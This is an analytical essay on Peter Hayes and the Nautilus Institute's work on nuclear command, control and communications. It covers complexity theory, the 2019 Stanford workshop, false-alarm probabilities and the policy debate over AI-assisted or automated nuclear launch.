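# Peter Hayes and the Nautilus Institute on AI in nuclear command and control

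## Peter Hayes, the Nautilus Institute and nuclear command systems

Peter Hayes is an Australian-born researcher who co-founded the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a small think tank in Berkeley, California, and still directs it. The Institute works on nuclear weapons, energy and the environment in the Asia-Pacific. From about 2015, Hayes and his partners studied nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. Hayes worried mainly about the complexity of these systems, how those of several nuclear-armed states might react to one another in a crisis, and Korea. Artificial intelligence is a small part of this work, which treats it as one of several new technologies that might disrupt systems already hard to keep safe.

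AI was a minor item in the slides for a lecture Hayes gave in April 2018. Hayes (2018), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, listed seven sources of stress on these systems, starting with Russia and China. The last was "Disruptive AI, Q-Tech", which grouped AI with quantum technology.

### One warning, from satellite to launch crew

The easiest way to see what an NC3 system does is to follow a single warning through it. Most of the public detail concerns the United States, and *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on AI and NC3, gives a good recent account. Its author is Peter L. Hays, a space-policy specialist who teaches at George Washington University, and not Peter Hayes of Nautilus.

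Infrared satellites will probably detect a missile first, from the heat of its engines, and ground radars will follow. Software has done the first sorting for decades. Hays traces the automatic filtering of radar returns to a warning network that the US designed in the 1950s, and the automatic recognition of missile plumes to satellites of the 1970s. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the system generates an alert automatically when a signal crosses a preset threshold. In the US, at least two independent sensor systems must also have detected the threat. This rule guards against false positives, which are warnings of attacks that are not taking place.

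Alerts go to command centres such as the one at the Pentagon, where officers and analysts compare the feeds and judge whether the attack is real. Hayes's slides quote Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, who wrote in 1987 that conflicting sensor data were "not an aberration, but the norm". The staff's judgment can matter a great deal. In 1979 screens at several US command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack, and ten interceptor aircraft took off. The staff contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and called off the alarm after six minutes. Hayes, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, links the error to a software test on a new computer that also fed the live displays. The engineers never reproduced the error.

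If officers judge a warning credible, they bring in the president through a series of conference calls, which cover the sensor data, then the possible responses, then the order. Only the president can authorise US nuclear use. A military aide carries the war plans, and the president keeps a card of codes to verify their identity. Software in the command centres shows the options and their likely consequences.

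Once a person has decided, officers use a program to quickly compose a short coded message. They send it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which reaches submarines under water. Launch crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together to fire. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that need the right code. Unlike a land-based missile, a bomber can still turn back after launch.

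### Where AI could come in

The older programs follow thresholds and instructions that engineers set in advance, while newer AI learns patterns from data. It could be used at nearly every stage, but Saltini and colleagues expect it mostly in early warning and in decision support, where software sorts data, assesses threats or suggests options and a person decides. An AI system might combine readings from many sensors to tell a warhead from a decoy, or a launch from a solar reflection. It might model for the president's advisers how an adversary would respond to each option. It could also re-rank targets as intelligence comes in, or route messages around jamming.

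One program already characterises an attack and another writes the message conveying the order, but a person makes the decision between those steps. A state would have automated launch if a machine could go from an assessed warning to a valid order once certain conditions held, with no fresh decision by a person. Saltini and colleagues state explicitly that the present US systems make no launch decisions.

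Some people want to close the gap to save time. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and weaponised AI may leave a president too little time to make a considered decision and send the order. Its title comes from the nickname of a Soviet system for striking back even after an attack had killed the leadership. Official policy opposes this. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. The US Congress also adopted a policy statement in the defence act for 2025, quoted by Hays, that AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution".

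However, a rule about who decides does not settle how AI may influence the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US lieutenant general, is more worried that a leader won't know AI has shaped the information on the screen than that a machine will launch weapons. Shanahan points out that intelligence tools outside the nuclear system feed into it, and that people under stress tend to trust machines too much. A president might then formally make the decision after a model had in effect narrowed the options to one.

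Analysts disagree about how far nuclear states have gone in integrating AI into NC3. Shanahan found no evidence, as of September 2025, that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it highly likely that integration was under way. They cite partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence because the laboratories do research and do not run the command system. Their better evidence is the testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also spoke of "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". Given that testimony, Shanahan's statement about intentions looks too strong, although intending to use AI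 is still some way from having a working model in the warning chain.

### Always, never and the clock

Two demands conflict all along this chain: positive control, which means that the weapons work when the leader orders their use, and negative control, which means that nobody can ever use them otherwise. Americans in the field call the pair the "always/never" rule. An electronic lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also blocks an authorized launch if an attack has cut the links and the code cannot get through. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can let field commanders fire on their own authority, but this raises the risk of a launch that no leader wanted.

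AI could serve either demand. Hayes thinks it might help authenticate orders and detect tampering. He also notes that the designers of the locks meant them to slow the process and allow a last human check, which conflicts with software built for speed.

The conflict is worst under launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for missiles from a nearby submarine. Detection, checking, the conference calls, the decision, the order and the time the missiles need to get away must all fit within that time. Shanahan describes the decision process in such a case as lasting "mere minutes".

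A state can avoid this deadline by waiting. It can hold fire until the first warheads explode, or ride out the whole attack and retaliate with whatever survives, which is the main reason for keeping missiles on submarines. US plans include elements of all these approaches, and Washington is deliberately vague about which it would follow. Clearer warning data would, as Hayes says, give leaders more of the available time to talk to each other. But the pressure for faster AI comes largely from the wish to fire before the warheads arrive, and a state content to wait would feel much less of it.

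### Hayes and his institute

Hayes came to nuclear weapons issues through environmental campaigning. His parents were agricultural scientists who ran a dairy farm in Victoria. In *Founding Friends of the Earth Australia*, Hayes (2015) recalls that the family knew fallout from French nuclear tests in the Pacific was reaching their grass and milk. In November 1972 he left the University of Melbourne to organise protests in Europe. He and Brice Lalonde, who led the French branch of Friends of the Earth, recruited a retired general, a priest and a non-violence activist to join Lalonde on a protest ship off the test site. French forces boarded the ship in July 1973. Back in Australia late that year, Hayes began building a national network for Friends of the Earth, a name that a couple of tiny groups were already using.

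From there he went to Nairobi as first director of the Environment Liaison Centre, a post he held from 1974 to 1976, according to 38 North's *Peter Hayes*. He took a history degree at Melbourne in 1977 and later a doctorate in energy and resources at the University of California, Berkeley. The MacArthur Foundation's *Peter J. Hayes* (2000) dates the doctorate to 1988, while The Conversation's *Peter Hayes* gives 1989. In 1992 he founded the Nautilus Institute with Lyuba Zarsky, with whom he had written *American Lake*, a book about nuclear weapons in the Pacific.

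The Nautilus Institute became known for its work in North Korea. Its staff put up wind turbines in the village of Unhari to give people light at night, and the MacArthur Foundation cited this work when it awarded Hayes a fellowship in 2000. The Institute's *History* credits such projects with reducing the danger of nuclear war and proliferation in Korea. That is a strong claim for a village wind project, given that North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. The same page also lists a daily news service on Asian security with 10,000 readers, the use of freedom-of-information law to obtain American nuclear plans, and a network of energy experts that included both Koreas. Hayes has visited North Korea seven times, according to APLN's *Peter Hayes*.

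The Nautilus Institute remains small. It took in about $880,000 in 2019, and the main listing on its *Staff* page now includes only Hayes, who is also an honorary professor at the University of Sydney. The Seoul office is inactive.

### The NC3 work from 2015 to 2024

Nautilus worked on its two NC3 workshops with Technology for Global Security, whose publications are now held by the Institute for Security and Technology, and with Stanford University's Preventive Defense Project. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation paid for both workshops. The later studies of Northeast Asia involved the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), where Hayes is senior research adviser, and Nagasaki University's Research Center for Nuclear Weapons Abolition (RECNA).

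- February 2015: Hayes (2015), in *Nuclear command-and-control in the Millennials era*, described all national NC3 systems together as one "meta-system".
- February 2018: Hayes proposed an independent global warning system as a check on social media storms, in an essay on the Nautilus Institute site.
- March 2018: He published a study of the August 1976 crisis in Korea, and an essay on quantum technology and NC3.
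- October 2018: Nautilus and its partners held the workshop behind the Nautilus Institute's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2019).
- January 2019: Some fifty experts met at Stanford to discuss NC3 worldwide.
- May 2019: Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, summarised that meeting and promised 29 papers.
- May to October 2019: Papers appeared, among them Bracken (2019), in *NC3 in a Multipolar Nuclear World*, and Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*
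- November 2019: Hayes (2019), in *Social Media Arrives on the Nuclear Stage*, drew policy lessons from the 2018 workshop.
- January 2022: APLN's *Possible Nuclear Use Cases in NEA* (2022) opened the joint study of how a nuclear war in Northeast Asia might start.
- 2022: Hayes and three co-editors brought out *WMD in Asia-Pacific* with APLN and RECNA.
- 2023–24: The Northeast Asia project continued, with work on the humanitarian effects of nuclear use.

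None of these titles mentions AI, though some of the Stanford papers deal with it. Philip Reiner links this work to the current debate, having written the 2019 synthesis report with Hayes and the 2025 primer on AI and NC3 with two co-authors.

Hayes and the Institute have since turned to law. In January 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *‘All Options Are on the Table’* (Hood and Cormier 2026), a paper from a project with Nautilus. The paper calls for stronger international law against nuclear threats, and Hayes gave the opening remarks at a webinar about it. In an essay published on the Nautilus Institute site on 25 October 2026, he applies the same body of law to Korea. He concludes that law cannot by itself prevent nuclear threats or nuclear use, but offers the vocabulary and instruments for a settlement.

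## Hayes's theory of linked command systems and his case for restraint

Hayes's main idea is that the nuclear command systems of rival states react to each other so closely that they form one larger system. A small fault in one country could then grow as other countries respond to it. Most of the theory comes from earlier work by the sociologist Charles Perrow, Scott Sagan and Ashton Carter.

### Complexity and coupling

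Perrow set out his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He sorted systems by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its staff, and he called such accidents "normal".

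The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management. Surprises that come quickly require precise orders from the centre, while surprises that nobody can foresee require giving people on the spot freedom to improvise. Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both at once. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, argues that the great powers face this problem because they use some of the same links and missiles for conventional and nuclear war.

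The US system is complex. Officials counted 107 separate systems within it in 2017 and more than 200 by 2020, though they may have counted differently. In the 2018 lecture, Hayes cites new satellite terminals for carrying nuclear orders, which ran on about 1.3 million lines of code. In September 2011, more than 100 software faults were still unfixed, and engineers were finding new ones about as fast as they fixed old ones.

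Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the history of American nuclear weapons. In one of his cases, on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey warned the bomber command in Omaha that a missile had been launched from Cuba. The operators were running a software test that simulated such a launch when a satellite they hadn't been told to expect appeared on the screen. The other radars that might have corrected the mistake weren't working. A few minutes after the predicted impact in Florida, nobody had detected an explosion.

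In his 1987 essay, as Hayes summarises it, Carter explains why adding a second sensor, the usual protection against a faulty one, has limits. Independent sensors are very unlikely to give the same false report on the same day, but they may share a hidden weakness. Extra sensors also produce more conflicting readings and need more software to combine them, and that software can fail. Too much redundancy could therefore make officers more likely both to miss a real attack and to believe in a false one. Carter thought a mistaken launch was more likely during a limited nuclear attack that officers had misjudged.

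### From one national system to the meta-system

Carter also asked how these lessons would apply to American and Soviet forces "treated as one gigantic interacting system" but, as Hayes remarks, then moved on. Sagan raised the same problem but had no access to the Soviet side. Paul Bracken had already argued in a 1982 dissertation that the two systems were tightly coupled. Hayes went further by making the combined system, which he calls a "meta-system", his main subject and extending it to every nuclear-armed state.

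Rival command systems are linked mainly through surveillance. Each side uses satellites, radars and listening posts to track the other's forces and intercept some of its orders, so a change in one country's alert level becomes warning data for another. In the 2015 essay, Hayes argues that the combined system could fail even if every part worked as designed, much as two sound airliners can collide. Improving one country's system would then not be enough, and might even increase the danger if the improved system still passed errors on.

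How far an error spreads depends partly on how the command system is organised. Hayes thinks during the Cold War the separate US regional commands tended to contain errors, while the centralised Soviet system spread them quickly.

In *Complexity and Weapons of Mass Destruction in Northeast Asia*, Hayes and Cavazos try to show how much the problem has grown by counting pairs of nuclear-armed states. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which gives 21 for seven states, 28 for eight and 136 for seventeen. This overstates the danger because it includes allies such as the United States and Britain. The 2015 essay has a better method, which counts only pairs of states that threaten each other. By that count, there were seven pairs at the height of the Cold War and sixteen in 2015.

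The chapter's stronger argument, which it takes from Bracken, is that a three-way standoff adds an uncertainty that a two-way standoff doesn't have. Besides guessing what its rivals will do, each side must wonder whether one of them is holding fire in the hope that the other two will destroy each other.

### How one fault could pass through two countries

In 1979, a software test reached live US warning screens and set off a false alarm. According to Hayes's slides, message errors caused interceptor aircraft to be alerted, and the president's emergency command plane took off after staff had already declared the alarm false.

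The slides don't cover what Soviet officers saw that day. Only the first step below therefore happened, and the rest illustrates the theory:

1. Test data reach the live screens, and US officers alert their air defences.
2. Soviet radars and listening posts pick up the aircraft and the radio traffic. Their reports are accurate.
3. Soviet officers know nothing of the test. Used to a centralised system, they assume that someone in Washington has ordered all of this, perhaps to prepare a strike.
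4. Moscow raises its own alert, and the order spreads quickly to missile and submarine crews.
5. US sensors detect the Soviet movements, which seem to confirm the first warning even though that warning caused them.

American officers would now have two signs of an attack, both caused by the same software test. Soviet alert movements would not meet the US rule that two sensor systems must detect a threat, but they would make officers more likely to believe the next unclear reading.

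Some historical evidence supports the middle steps. Sagan thought that Moscow may have known more about British bomber activity in October 1962 than civilian leaders in Washington did, and may have seen more coordination in allied moves than there was. In 1979 the staff stopped the process at the first step. They took six minutes, which was quick enough for missiles from the Soviet Union, but Hayes puts the warning time for submarine-launched missiles at only 5 to 15 minutes.

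### What Hayes says about AI and automation

Hayes has written little about AI under his own name. The 2018 lecture groups AI and quantum technology as one item but develops only the quantum part, covering secure communications, codes, heavy computation, the detection of hidden weapons and command posts, and the checking of agreements. In *Nuclear Command-and-Control in the Quantum Era*, Hayes (2018) describes his thoughts on quantum effects as speculation.

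In the 2015 essay, which is about automation more generally, Hayes asks whether computerised control gives commanders an "illusion of central control". He also warns that information passes through several layers of algorithms and analysts, which may mislead a user who doesn't know how it was first collected.

His most direct statement on AI is a short passage in the 2021 paper, which groups AI with drones, cyberwarfare and quantum computing as technologies that states are adding to old equipment. These technologies might lower the risk of war by reducing both missed attacks and false alarms. But they might also make a government less sure that its command system would survive, and so encourage it to use nuclear weapons early. This could happen even if the AI made no mistakes, because a leader's fear of losing control is enough. Hayes doesn't say which effect he expects to be larger.

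The same paper describes some existing automation without judging it. Russia reportedly has an automated launch system for use if its command posts are destroyed. Since 1998, China has partly automated how it sends strike orders to its mobile missile brigades. North Korea also has automated links to its launchers.

The essay, the lecture and the 2021 passage on new technology contain no explicit argument against automated launch, but one can be inferred from Hayes's premises. A machine that fired on warning would remove the kind of human check that stopped the 1979 alarm. If two rivals had such machines, each could react to the other's alert before anyone could explain that the alert was a mistake.

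The inference is weaker for a machine that fires only after nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. A false radar reading alone couldn't set it off, and a leader who trusted it might feel less pressure to launch on warning. That would give the leader the extra time Hayes wants. But the machine would have to judge the situation after real explosions had damaged or confused its sensors, and Carter expected trouble with warning data in those conditions.

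### Slower decisions, shared data and a code of conduct

Hayes generally advises slowing systems down and keeping them apart. The 2015 essay recommends separating nuclear from conventional communications, storing warheads away from missiles, and keeping simple backups that don't depend on computer networks. He admits that slower systems sound odd after decades of spending on faster ones, but he thinks that when a leader has only minutes to decide, even good data are only partly useful and may create false confidence.

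He also wants states to share early-warning data. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to set up a joint centre in Moscow to do this, but by 2015 Hayes considered the plan moribund. He proposes instead a network of two-way exchanges, open to non-nuclear states, with a parallel warning system run by civil society. An outside source could have helped the Soviet officers in the example above. But a shared feed would also add another link between rivals, and its errors would spread to everyone who relied on it.

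Another proposal is to trade warheads for better command systems. Carter's rough list from the 1980s had 730 important US command sites, and the US planned to have 794 missiles and bombers in 2018. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of these 1,524 targets would need 3,048 warheads, more than the 1,862 strategic warheads that Hayes says Russia has deployed. Extra command sites could therefore protect a small arsenal, but they would also make the system more complex, which fits badly with Hayes's advice to keep it simple.

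The most developed proposal is a global code of conduct for NC3, modelled on the voluntary Hague code on ballistic missiles of 2002. The 2018 draft has nine norms. Several forbid attacks on a rival's leaders, sensors or communications, and these have little to do with automation. Automated launch would affect others:

| Draft norm | Effect of automated launch |
|---|---|
| Two people for every launch decision and step | Clear breach, since nobody takes part once the conditions are met |
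| No countermeasures that reduce decision time | Probable breach if the machine fires on warning, since a rival would have less time to correct a mistake |
| A legitimate and accountable command authority | Arguable, since a leader might approve the machine in advance |
| Separate nuclear and conventional communications | No breach unless the machine uses shared links |

The two-person norm would affect much more than automation. Hayes pointed out in 2021 that an American president can order a nuclear strike alone, while Russia appears to require at least two of three officials to agree. The US system would therefore violate the norm even without AI.

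In 2021, Hayes considered a binding treaty on NC3 inconceivable and treated modern hotlines between nuclear powers as the urgent first step. Secrecy is a serious obstacle to stronger measures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes a similar point about AI and suggests that states set their own limits because an agreement would be hard to verify.

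### The officers who refused

Hayes's last safeguard is a soldier's refusal to carry out a manifestly illegal nuclear order. He argues that soldiers have a duty under humanitarian law to refuse, and that states which have banned nuclear weapons should offer sanctuary to those who do so. The lecture relies on three main cases.

In October 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported that Captain William Bassett had received an authenticated order on Okinawa in October 1962 to fire nuclear missiles at China and Russia. According to its account, Bassett noticed that the alert level was too low for a launch, challenged the order, and kept the missiles on the ground until a stand-down order came. In December 2015 *Stars and Stripes* reported that other veterans of the missile force denied the story. Hayes cited both articles in 2021 but still counted Okinawa among twelve near misses.

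In the second case, Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine during the same crisis, voted against firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. In the third, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983 when the computers reported incoming American missiles. Petrov judged the reports false. Sunlight on high clouds, in a rare alignment with the satellite's orbit, had caused them.

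Arkhipov used a vote that the procedure gave him, and Petrov assessed a warning. Only Bassett is said to have refused an authenticated launch order, and his story is the disputed one. The cases therefore support shared decisions and human checks on warnings better than they support a duty to disobey.

Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, applies this history to AI, arguing that AI makes it more likely that nobody will stop the next launch. Petrov's case supports this argument because the machine was wrong and a person caught the error. But people also caused some of the false alarms, including by running tests on live equipment. We also can't infer from a few famous successes how often a tired officer would have believed a false warning.

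### How well the theory holds up

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", such as the political scientist Todd La Porte, have studied how some organisations run dangerous technology with very few accidents. They credit training, overlapping checks and a culture in which staff report mistakes. Hayes presents both views in his slides, and the near misses fit either one. In the 1979 alarm, for example, test data reached live screens, but trained staff had time to find the mistake.

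A 2007 incident poses problems for both sides. An American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for 36 hours the warheads lacked the required protection. Overlapping checks failed one after another because people skipped them. That counts against confidence in high reliability, but nothing about the incident was fast or tightly coupled.

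Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects parts of both theories. In a 2004 paper that Hayes's lecture cites, she and two co-authors argued that Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can design out dangerous interactions and don't have to rely on redundancy. They also argued that reliability and safety differ, since reliable parts can combine to cause an accident. The second point is consistent with Hayes's view, and his remedies fit the first, since they assume that better design can reduce the danger. Leveson's objection to Perrow mainly weakens the claim that an accident is inevitable, which Hayes's argument doesn't require. Hayes thanks both Leveson and La Porte for comments on a draft of the 2015 essay.

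A bigger weakness is that nobody has measured coupling between states. Sagan raised this problem in a footnote, and Hayes still listed it as an open research question in 2018, along with detailed simulations of how national systems interact. Without a measure, the theory can explain how a cascade might happen, but researchers can't use it to estimate how likely one is or whether a given use of AI would raise the odds. They could start by comparing how long a false alarm takes to change a rival's alert level with how long staff need to cancel the alarm, but governments keep the necessary data secret.

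There is also a case that better technology would give leaders more time. Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2014 that a networked command system would "enhance Presidential decision time and space". His argument was about networks, but it extends to AI, because the president has longer to think if software sorts the data in seconds. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) adds that AI could improve early warning and make retaliatory forces harder to destroy. The second benefit fits Hayes's theory well, since a state that expects its forces to survive can wait.

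Whether faster processing helps depends on what governments do with the minutes it saves. They could give the president more time, or they could plan around a shorter process and lose the margin for catching errors. Software quality also matters, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out that there is no training data from nuclear wars. A model could learn from test launches what a missile looks like, but it would have no real examples of a nuclear attack. Hayes's preference for slower systems seems sound for the final decision but is less convincing for sorting sensor data, where a quick and accurate answer could have ended the 1979 alarm sooner.

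### What states have accepted

States have so far accepted only a small part of what Hayes wants. The Biden–Xi agreement of November 2024 and the US policy statement for 2025 both concern human control over the decision to launch. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Washington and Beijing remain opaque about AI's role in their command systems. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the United States, Russia and China haven't agreed on what meaningful human control would require in practice.

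Experts who met for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) saw considerable room for new policy on AI in NC3. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warned of a more dangerous era without new restraints. A promise that a human will decide doesn't protect decision time, separate nuclear from conventional systems or give rivals a way to check a warning. Interceptors took off during the 1979 alarm even though people were in charge throughout.

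## Expert evidence from the 2019 Stanford workshop and its papers

Hayes built his theory mostly from Cold War scholarship. On 22 and 23 January 2019, he and his partners held a workshop at Stanford University's Hoover Institution for people who had run, engineered or studied nuclear command systems. The agenda included AI, along with social media, quantum computing, cyberwarfare and autonomous vehicles.

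### How the meeting worked

On the first day, participants discussed the command systems of individual countries. On the second, they examined the American system in more detail and looked for lessons in other complex technology, such as the electricity grid. The meeting was closed, and participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. In their synthesis report, Hayes and colleagues mention fifty experts, but the figure in an appendix is "about 30 experts plus observer participants from relevant agencies". The observers may explain the difference.

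Only the rapporteur and the conveners are responsible for the report's contents. They took no votes, and where the report uses phrases such as "one participant", readers can't tell whether a view came from a former commander or an academic, or how many people shared it. Its claims about AI therefore show only that at least one informed person held them.

The conveners listed 29 signed papers, and the archive of the Institute for Security and Technology holds 27 of them. It tags only three with AI: Elsa Kania's on China, Nancy Leveson's on engineering and Daryl Press's on crisis instability. The two missing papers are Sam Savage's on false positives and Curtis McGiffin's on the next generation of NC3, and both sound relevant to automation.

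Hayes said little about AI in his opening talk. He said the United States was about to rebuild its nuclear command and control system with AI, quantum and cyber technologies, "each of which is only beginning to be understood".

### What participants said about AI

The participants thought AI might steady nuclear relations by improving early warning and data processing, but might also create new ways to fail, including forged information and tampering with the software that advises commanders. They noted that machine learning was mostly untested "in the wild" and could behave unpredictably outside test conditions. Several times, a participant warned about hype. Others expected AI, together with 5G and big data, to transform warfare regardless of its effect on nuclear command.

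The workshop participants worried most about China. The United States has to replace decades-old equipment, while China was adding new technology to a much simpler system. Participants thought Beijing might adopt AI early without clearly understanding its weaknesses. According to the synthesis report, China's upgrades already relied heavily on the early introduction of AI and quantum technology.

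Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, was more careful. She worked from Chinese-language textbooks, official commentaries and technical papers, and found plenty of military research on AI. Researchers at the missile force's engineering university were using machine learning to classify satellite images, and credible reports described a planned decision-support system for submarine commanders. Some Chinese military thinkers expected people eventually to leave the decision loop entirely. But Kania found no "unambiguous evidence" that China had put AI into its nuclear command system. Both accounts could be right if the AI was in intelligence systems that supply information to the nuclear command system but aren't part of it. On whether the command system itself uses AI, Kania's signed paper is better evidence than an anonymous summary.

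Kania also described how Chinese priorities might shape such a system. Chinese strategists worried mainly about missing a real attack, because their early warning was weak, and they had less experience of false alarms than the Americans or Russians. They were also discussing a "rapid reaction" posture much like launch on warning. AI could reassure Beijing that it would see an attack coming, but it could also produce more false positives, since little relevant data exists to train it on.

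Participants heard that Russia already used algorithms to interpret its warning data, with a human operator who monitored them and rarely needed to correct the result. The synthesis report gives no figures, so the rare corrections could mean that the algorithms are good or that operators have stopped questioning them. Participants also mentioned natural phenomena that the algorithms did not yet cover. Sunlight on clouds was once such a phenomenon, and it caused the false alarm that Petrov caught in 1983.

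### Software that fails without AI

The participants had firmer evidence about ordinary software. Their main example was the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), a set of satellite terminals meant to carry nuclear and conventional orders through an attack. Between 2002 and 2010 its developers wrote 1.3 million lines of code, and reviewers counted over a hundred anomaly reports. In a later evaluation, software problems stopped some terminals from receiving nuclear orders, and some messages that arrived had corrupted content.

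That is a failure of positive control, and no AI was involved. Some participants blamed the desire to give all users every function on the same equipment. One was terrified that modernisation would make the whole system too complex to be secure. Others replied that engineers could build a radically simpler system that would still let a president send orders under nuclear attack.

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson 2019) takes the strictest position on AI of any of the workshop papers. Leveson credits the safety record of nuclear weapons to simple mechanical devices and to engineers who kept software out of critical functions. She wants future systems to use as little software as possible, and under her rules "unassurable technologies like AI are prohibited". By "unassurable" she means that nobody can demonstrate in advance that the technology will behave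 safely.

Her argument rests on accidents in which every part worked. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. An antenna was in the way, so the software switched to a better-placed missile, which was live. The pilot had followed instructions and the software had worked as designed. Testing each part more thoroughly would not have helped, because the fault was in how the parts fitted together.

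Leveson's alternative is to start from the event to be prevented and work back through every command that could cause it. In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used this method on its interceptor system. The analysts found, among other problems, that a test command could reach a live launcher for a brief period after a switch from simulators to live interceptors. Something similar went wrong in 1979, when test data reached live warning screens.

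The method doesn't settle whether AI should be banned everywhere. Leveson reports that carmakers use it widely on autonomous systems, so engineers can at least set limits on some automation. Her proposed ban is most convincing for functions that can release a weapon, and less convincing for a program that sorts satellite images if people can check its output against other sources.

### How much an alarm is worth

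Participants also saw a demonstration of a "False Positives Calculator" and discussed why people underestimate the chance that an alarm is false. An example with invented numbers shows the problem.

Suppose the chance of an attack at any given check is 1 in 100,000. A sensor catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. In ten million checks, there would be 100 attacks. The sensor would catch 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

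A second alarm may change this a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the two sensors can fail for the same reason:

| What officers know | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | about 1% |
| Two alarms from fully independent sensors | about 91% |
| Two alarms, where a shared fault causes one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms | about 9% |
| Two alarms from sensors that share every fault | about 1% |
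| One alarm in a crisis, when the prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | about 50% |

Even a modest weakness shared by two sensors removes most of the value of the second. AI can create such weaknesses because two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and one program that merges several feeds can introduce its own error into all of them.

The example also suggests that a better model would need to raise fewer false alarms. Catching every attack instead of 99% would leave the chance that a single alarm is real at about 1%, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to about 9%. A government that mainly fears missing an attack, as Kania describes China's, might instead tune its system to catch more attacks and accept more false alarms.

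False alarms have come in clusters. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, notes that three more malfunctions set off American warning systems within months of the 1979 alarm.

### How long a president should have

Davis, a former Pentagon official who later worked at RAND, argued that the United States could reasonably wait many hours before answering a surprise nuclear attack. He therefore thought it should keep launch on warning, which he called "launch under attack", only as an option under extreme alert, and not as the default even then. He also wanted a second authority, such as the defense secretary or congressional leaders, to agree before a president could use nuclear weapons first.

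Davis supported modernising the arsenal and opposed further cuts in US strategic weapons. He does not discuss AI directly, but two of his points apply to it. He thought that NC3 software had become too complex for anyone to verify fully, and he wanted decision aids to be free of any bias towards military warfighting. A model that ranked strike options but left out the option of waiting would have that bias.

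Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, also wanted to move beyond the Cold War's "multiple choice test", in which a president picks one of several large attack plans. He proposed much better conferencing between leaders, advisers, allies and possibly adversaries, which would require more communications technology.

Bracken doubted that leaders understood the forces they commanded. In 1961 officers assured the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that America's nuclear forces were safe and secure. McNamara sent an assistant to check, and the assistant found widespread violations of the two-person rule and badly implemented warhead locks. Bracken expected similar gaps today. He thought algorithms and machine learning would make the problem harder, because they now produce much of the information that leaders must judge.

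The participants disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted more people involved in a launch decision, while others feared that this would slow decisions in a crisis and make them less rational. Some wanted Silicon Valley's help with security, but security practitioners thought only continuous work by trained professionals would be enough. Davis was also sceptical of two norms in Hayes's draft code of conduct, the ban on attacking a rival's command system and the separation of nuclear from conventional communications.

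### The "dead hand" dispute

In August 2019, after the workshop, McGiffin and Adam Lowther published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* on the website *War on the Rocks*. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct US forces faster than a president could, using responses decided in advance. This would be automated launch, since the person who chose the responses might have done so years earlier.

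Luke O'Brien argued against the idea on the same site in September. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected it the same month and said nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated to use AI. In November, Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener argued for limited uses of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology describes their article as a call for a more nuanced discussion.

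The case for a dead hand depends largely on whether a president has to decide within minutes. If Davis is right about waiting, the United States could avoid that problem by changing its plans. Supporters of a dead hand can answer that submarines may survive an attack with nobody left to give them orders. Davis would respond by protecting the presidential succession and, under high alert, allowing the option of delegating authority beforehand. That has risks too, but it leaves the decision with a person who can ask whether the warning makes sense.

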